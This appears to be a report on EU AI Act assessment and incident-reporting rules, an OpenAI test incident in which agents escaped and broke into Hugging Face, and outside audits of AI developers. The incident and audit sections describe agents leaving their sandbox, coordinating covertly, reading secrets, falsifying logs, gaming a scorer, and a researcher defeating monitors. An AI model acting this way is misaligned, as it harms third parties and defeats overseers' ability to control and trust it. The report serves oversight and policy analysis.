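6. It returns for periodic audits, in which it can retest the system, and the company has to let it into the offices where the work is done.

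The company still has to sign the declaration, add the CE mark and register the system. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product. The notified body has to reassess the system before extending the certificate.

On paper, a notified body's assessment is much more thorough than a New York bias audit, whose auditors often struggled to get any data. In practice, its thoroughness will depend on the notified body, which starts from the provider's own documents and decides for itself whether the provider's tests are good enough. Outside assessment of biometrics may also become less common, because once complete standards exist, a provider that follows them can do without a notified body, even though the technology will be just as sensitive.

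### AI inside a regulated product

A sepsis alert sold in Europe would normally count as a medical device. Its manufacturer would follow the procedure in medical device law, and the assessor would check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. If a product's use is also on the Act's list, the procedure in the law covering that product still takes precedence.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment by a notified body if they have followed harmonised standards. The amended Act keeps that option for products with an AI component, provided the manufacturer has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

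Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own name, object that this approach borrows its idea of risk from laws written for other dangers. An AI component is high-risk only if the product around it already needed an outside assessment, and the borrowed procedures may not suit AI. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, raised a related concern about proposals to leave more products to their own laws. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), she gives the example of a doll with a chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful, which a toy law written for other hazards might not cover.

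In the end, lawmakers moved only machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Reassessment, and why drift does not trigger it

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended text from Osborne Clarke defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The hiring company would need a new assessment if it started selling its tool as a way to choose which employees to dismiss, but not if the tool learned from new applications within limits that the company described at the outset.

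A provider assessed by a notified body has to report to it any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. A provider that assesses itself makes that decision alone and has an incentive to classify its updates as minor.

If a recession changes who applies for jobs, the tool may begin to rank people badly even though nobody has changed it. This drift is not a modification, so under the Act only monitoring would reveal it.

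### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "actively and systematically" throughout their lifetime, and to check that the systems still comply. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this monitoring must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, the monitoring must also cover interactions with other AI systems. Manufacturers that already have a monitoring plan under product law can add the AI elements to it.

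The Act leaves the content of the plan largely to the provider. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template, but it now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one, three months before the first providers will need it. Lawmakers wanted providers to be able to fit monitoring to their own organisations, which is reasonable because a sepsis alert and a credit score need very different checks. But a provider could easily satisfy a vague plan. A useful plan for the hiring tool would name the figures to track (such as selection rates by sex and age for each version of the software), the limits that trigger a review, and the person who can withdraw an update.

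The provider also depends on its customers for data. The seller of a hiring tool sees the scores the tool produces, but only the employer knows whom it interviewed and how the new staff performed. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so a careful provider would require them by contract to share it.

### Reporting serious incidents

When something goes badly wrong, Article 73 requires the provider to tell the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The provider should report as soon as it has established a link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the outer limits:

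| Incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

These periods run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The first report can be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, and it has to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A provider would therefore be wise to keep a working copy of any faulty update it rolls back. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

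The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer must take over the provider's obligations if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. To avoid double reporting, incidents involving medical devices fall under Article 73 only if they breach fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance treats critical infrastructure that is subject to equivalent reporting rules the same way.

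The reporting rules suit accidents better than statistical harm. An engineer notices when a power grid fails, but if a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants, each rejection looks ordinary, and the breach becomes visible only when someone compares the rates. A provider that never compares them may never become "aware" of anything to report, so for systems of this kind, how well Article 73 works depends on the quality of the monitoring under Article 72.

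### Duties that bind nobody yet

The postponement covers the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them and their providers. It does not include Articles 43, 72 and 73, so all three formally began to apply on 2 August 2026.

Readers of the Act disagree about what that means. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists monitoring and incident reporting as duties that providers of high-risk AI in products have had since that date. But according to a working paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act may apply but "do not yet have practical effect".

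The paper discussed the proposal rather than the final law, and its example was Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Its reasoning applies equally to Articles 72 and 73, since both bind only providers of high-risk systems. This reading is also the more convincing one, because a company cannot breach a duty that applies only to a category with no members. On this reading, until December 2027 Article 73 does not require the provider of a listed system to report even a death, although other laws may.

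### Systems sold before the deadline

Some systems may never have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant deadline is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending law's recitals, which explain its purpose, selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If the hiring company sells a single copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without an assessment as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030.

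In Soares' report, which appeared before the law was final, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole". Caroli warned that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Lagodinsky and Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, expected the delay to encourage companies to rush their riskiest systems to market.

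The Commission's November 2025 proposal, in a copy published by the Council of the EU, justifies a delay by citing late appointments of national authorities and assessors, and a lack of standards and guidance. Parliament and the national governments accepted this reasoning and added that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

The lack of standards justifies the delay, but not a permanent exemption for older private-sector systems. Without standards, providers would have had to guess what compliance meant, and every provider of a biometric system would have needed a notified body when few, if any, were available. Lawmakers gave older public-sector systems until 2030 to comply, and could have set a date for private-sector ones too.

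How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Most commercial software changes often, so many older systems will probably come under the Act eventually, unless their providers can present each update as minor. Systems that nobody updates will stay exempt longest. They are especially exposed to drift, but the exemption also frees their providers from the monitoring duty.

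### The dispute over self-assessment

It is unclear how many notified bodies can already assess AI under the Act. The European Commission has to keep a public list of notified bodies, according to its *Article 35* page, but Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

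As a stopgap, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also check the AI in them, if an authority has verified their independence and competence. They have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the stopgap lasts 18 months, which would mean it ends about six months before the product requirements begin. It does not apply to biometric systems, whose providers may need a designated body by December 2027.

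This shortage is the best practical argument for self-assessment. If every hiring, credit and education system needed a certificate, providers could wait a long time for one, and the fees would burden small companies most. The original Act's recitals also note that professional certifiers' experience is mostly in product safety, where the risks are different. A provider knows its own system better than an outside assessor does, and remains legally responsible for it. Authorities can inspect the file later and fine a provider whose system doesn't meet the requirements.

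The argument against self-assessment is that a provider loses sales if it fails its own product. The provider also does not have to publish its test results, so it could repeat the mistakes in New York's posted audits, and only an authority would be entitled to see the file.

Using a notified body removes only part of this conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the providers. A provider can normally choose its assessor, so a body known for strictness may lose business. The amended Act partly remedies this for some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform. When these need an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body, though the provider still pays. Extending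 that arrangement to all biometric systems would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess.

The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity question is somewhat circular, because assessors have little reason to train staff to examine hiring tools until those tools need outside assessment. The amended Act lists biometrics and many kinds of product as specialisms for which a body can seek designation, but not hiring, credit or education.

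Evidence on the first condition will be scarce unless authorities look for it. They would learn more from random inspections than from waiting for complaints, as New York City does. Suppose authorities drew 60 hiring tools at random from the EU database and found serious faults in 12 of the self-assessments. Then probably between 12% and 32% of all registered hiring tools would have seriously faulty self-assessments, and even the lower figure would be a strong reason to bring in outside assessors. If authorities inspected 5% of the tools every year, each provider would also have about a 19% chance of being inspected within four years, the maximum term of a notified body's certificate for a listed use.

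## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: missed alerts and an outside investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on its own staff's coding work, and much less on research like this.

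### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
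| 5 July | An alert after an outage led staff to a serious compromise of shared software | Staff took the software offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data were safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence against OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

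Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* dates the team's first observations to about a month before the June alert. After that alert, two more weeks passed before the break-in began, and OpenAI took another nine days to learn that its own models were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate. That is true of the break-in, which no alert revealed while it was happening, but the monitoring worked on 27 June. The tool raised an alarm, and staff correctly traced it to agents using an unauthorised message board but let the run continue.

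### From an alert to a decision

In June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of receiving an alert that it is false. Its monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. By OpenAI's timeline, agents began reading 956 of the company's stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. A pause within an hour of the alert might have prevented that, if staff could already tell which run to pause. OpenAI is building software that can halt every test of a given type at once, which would make the rule much easier to follow.

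A pause is worth its cost when

chance of serious trouble × cost of the trouble > cost of the pause

Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in lost work and an escape would cost $1 million. Staff should pause once the chance of an escape exceeds 10%. Suppose also that the chance is 1% on an ordinary day, and that each warning sign is five times as likely when agents are out of control as when they are not. One sign raises the chance to about 5%, so someone who knows of only that sign could reasonably let the run continue. Three independent signs raise it to about 56%. If an escape would cost $4 million, the threshold drops to 2.5% and one sign is enough to justify a pause.

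OpenAI had about three such signs by 5 July, all involving the same shared software, but it did not connect them. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but even in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp that it existed or why it mattered. Staff therefore treated the 5 July compromise mainly as a security flaw. They fixed the flaw, but the agents still tended to look for ways out, and some reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. Anthropic made a similar mistake in August 2025, when it failed to connect complaints about Claude with a routine traffic change. A dated log of incidents, searchable by system and by test, would have helped both companies.

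Someone also needs clear authority to act. On-call staff in June "advised" that stopping was not required, so it is unclear whose decision it was. OpenAI now lets the people it pages end an experiment themselves, and it promises to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system and approve a restart. Approving a restart deserves as much care as pausing a run, because the break-in followed a restart that OpenAI had approved. The people who want a test's results should probably not approve its restart.

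The new rule could fail if there are too many alerts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor checks 20,000 agents a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff will get 20 false alerts a day, or ten hours of work at 30 minutes each. Staff may start dismissing alerts quickly to avoid pausing everything. Grouping alerts from the same test would reduce the load and make a pattern easier to see.

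OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had already studied this one in detail when it made the claim. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

### Three investigators, six days

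After the incident, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no fee but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

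The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The team was not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, response or repair plans. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

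The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

### What the outsiders added

The team found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented any such check. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than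 we thought* acknowledges that Platformer had too.

The motive matters for prevention because a company that believed its agents wanted the answers might just lock the answers away, which would not have helped here. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that could not be solved as instructed. OpenAI's figures support this explanation. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A company could remove such tasks, or at least watch the agents working on them most closely.

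The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found three to six that briefly considered it, but none that tried. A company therefore can't count on one agent in a large group to report the others.

Some of the team's most useful work was checking whether it had been given enough data. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. A sample that small is consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%, but OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

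OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied a much larger set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board that week. On this last visit, they also discovered that agents had falsified parts of some records. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have used less than a third of the evidence and missed the falsified records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but it was not obliged to.

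### Reading a thousand transcripts with an unreliable assistant

Most of the transcripts were long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if they averaged only two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading and checked samples of the agents' work by hand.

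Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the team sometimes took a long time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

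METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but says it might not have recognised one. The simpler findings, such as the number of messages, are fairly reliable, but the accounts of what particular agents intended are less certain. Repeating part of the analysis with a second company's model would have been a useful check, for the same reason that Petri 2.0 uses judges from three companies, though it would not have removed errors that all current models tend to make.

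Agents had falsified entries in just over 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR considers larger undetected changes unlikely, because it would expect to have seen some half-successful attempts, but it can't rule them out. Many transcripts were also missing small stretches of activity for technical reasons. Companies that want to be able to investigate incidents should keep a copy of the logs where the agents under test can't reach it.

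### Whether a company can redact an independent report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Critics object that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the period and the questions, supplies the data and can delete passages. The investigators also need the company's goodwill to be invited again.

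METR concedes part of this. It says it needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that the team worried about discouraging them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. But the investigators stand by their conclusions, and they had a way to warn readers about important redactions. A statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted.

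This is a good answer to the suspicion that the published findings are false or that OpenAI secretly removed the worst ones, but it doesn't address the complaint about scope, because investigators can't report a redaction of something they were never allowed to examine. The investigation also falls short of Adan and colleagues' standard for independence, though it was still far more informative than OpenAI's account alone. Its terms didn't stop the investigators from speaking publicly afterwards. Platformer quotes one of them, Ajeya Cotra, writing on her own blog that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is her personal judgement and not a finding of the report.

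Politicians soon took up the complaint. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI* reports that Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details". When Congressman Greg Casar asked for the logs, OpenAI did not release them and pointed him to the work by METR and Redwood, among other things. A company can thus use a limited investigation as a reason to refuse a broader one.

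In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited findings by outside researchers, who had not needed the company's permission to investigate. They had found nearly 20,000 posts, made over several weeks on an abandoned German website, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to the letter, the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew of the posts by June and took steps to cut off access. If so, the company had another early warning. Blumenthal, who is promoting a bill to require independent audits, asked when OpenAI knew about the posts and why it had not disclosed them.

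According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, OpenAI reported the German case under the EU's incident-reporting requirement. This was presumably the AI Act's requirement for the most capable general-purpose models, since the separate one for high-risk systems does not yet apply. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

### What METR wants next time

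METR published a proposal for such investigations shortly before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR wants AI companies to log every case in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 such cases at four companies.

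The proposal asks for considerably more than OpenAI granted:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What METR got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant activity from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
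| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned repairs address the cause | Outside the scope |

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR would allow a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts. The August report fits the description of this narrower investigation fairly well.

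So far only OpenAI has offered an account of the root cause. The company found that one of the training runs behind the research model had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this probing became more common as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. If this explanation is right, better isolation will contain such agents but won't stop training from producing more of them. OpenAI says it is changing its training as well. To check the explanation, outsiders would need the training records and a way to run the deactivated model in a sealed environment. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the model after the incident, but it should keep a copy that investigators can test.

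## Outside audits of companies that build the most capable models

METR investigated OpenAI's agents after they had attacked Hugging Face, but no incident prompted its inspection of four companies earlier in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, deals with one danger, which METR calls a "rogue deployment": a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

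### Means, motive and opportunity

METR wanted to know what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

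METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

The evidence on safeguards was mixed. The best models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which allows monitors to read it. But when a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks that models of the time would have found this very hard, because they would have had to plan in text that the monitor sees, whereas the researcher could plan in private. If Anthropic had been monitoring the researcher's notes, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

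METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The July break-in at Hugging Face is roughly what one would expect from this assessment.

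### The 44 incidents

Part of the evidence on motive is a public catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. They came from four places:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

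METR graded each of the 44 incidents on how far the agent went beyond its task and how hard it tried to conceal this. In 25 incidents the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

That last finding is less comforting than it sounds, because an agent that had successfully erased its tracks would probably not be in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that the companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

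The catalogue also can't show how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the most interesting attempts. Anthropic may have a large share only because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than the other companies do. Claude Opus 4.7 did the finer grading of severity, although seven of the incidents came from its own system card.

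### What the companies could keep out

The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they decided which of their non-public information it could contain. Until they had approved that information, they could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and then withdrew.

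METR rarely pushed back on redactions and mentioned them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which limits the report's practical value. For example, an insurer deciding which developer to cover would learn something about the industry's risk but very little about which company monitors its agents best.

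As in its later investigation at OpenAI, METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices. Companies it has worked with have also given METR access to models and free tokens for its research. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

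### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues had proposed more demanding audits in January 2026. Auditors would examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that develop through use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The main reason for this breadth is that an accurate audit of one product can still miss risks elsewhere in the company. A developer runs many models at once, and the one it sells may be the best controlled. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer can also add a tool or loosen a filter soon after the audit.

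Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out as an agent, through a long series of smaller steps. A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditors judged effective.

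### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues don't expect every audit to go equally deep. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much an auditor's conclusion is worth:

| Level | Time | Access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, plus selected documents and interviews | Gaps between paperwork and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
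| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all hardware use, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

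First-level auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding covers one system over a short period and is weak evidence about the company as a whole. Second-level auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they assume that nobody is deceiving them. Third-level auditors should catch most concealment, and fourth-level findings should be reliable even if the company is determined to cheat.

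Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest, as an example, counting a company as a leader if, in the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They don't assign the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, to particular companies. AAL-4 might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China, or if models become so dangerous that governments can't tolerate much uncertainty. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when they wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon.

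By these criteria, METR's assessment probably falls between the first two levels. It looked at how whole companies used AI, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But it covered a single month and relied heavily on what the companies said about their monitoring, except at Anthropic, where METR's researcher had tested the monitors.

An AAL-1 audit is roughly estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million about 0.2% of that revenue, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, which is a reason to treat their enthusiasm with some caution.

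### Calling in assessors when useful

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go, depending on the model, its risks and what the exercise is likely to reveal. Assessors can then do three kinds of work:

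- Confirmation is a check on the developer's own testing. If a company finds that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability, an assessor might rerun those tests. The assessor might also ask whether a hacking exercise measures real attacks or only puzzle-solving, and whether the results justify the company's safety claims.
- Robustness testing means that assessors choose their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.
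- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, for example in a classified field.

Supplementation can greatly improve a company's tests, but it isn't a check on the company because the outsider is doing part of the company's work. The other two kinds can be checks, but they cover a model's safety, not the whole organisation.

The Forum's approach directs scarce assessors to the models most likely to be dangerous, but it depends on developers recognising that they need help. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need even to pause the June test run. A developer with poor internal tests may also believe its model is far from any dangerous threshold, and so see little reason to ask an outsider.

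### The rules at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The accord came without dates, which the White House published in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

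| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by independent members of the board |

The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined anything. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle their own standards for their controls.

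The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The version published in July 2025 commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the independent tests if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers three of their four kinds of risk, whereas the California and New York laws on frontier AI fully cover only information security.

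Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of AI developers. The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Every year, it must also hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor must explain each deviation, and within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

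The law has some weak points. Companies write their own frameworks, so an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without showing that the promises were adequate. The penalty for a first violation, including skipping the audit, is at most $1 million, about the price of one AAL-2 audit, although later violations can cost $3 million each. The computing power threshold could also miss a very capable model that a company trained efficiently. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability because it is more closely tied to risk.

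Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

### Is a weak audit better than none?

The case for outside audits is that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models, and a close-knit team may stop voicing its doubts. Brundage and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice after regulators had relied too much on Boeing's own certification. They also note that British and American government testers have found problems in AI models that the developers then fixed before release.

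Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, partly because they have no good data for pricing it, and a standard audit could supply some. Audits could also help customers tell careful developers from careless ones, which can otherwise make the same safety claims while spending less on safety.

Opponents reply that the auditors would have little to judge by. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that TechNet, a group of technology executives, warned that Illinois would have private firms make highly subjective safety judgements without clear national standards. Six companies now have to find auditors in the same month, though the Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that their results were hard to compare.

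This is a good argument against punishing a company based on one auditor's opinion, but a much weaker one against giving auditors access. METR had no established template for its assessment, yet the public learned from it that a single person could defeat a leading company's monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves supported the Illinois bill.

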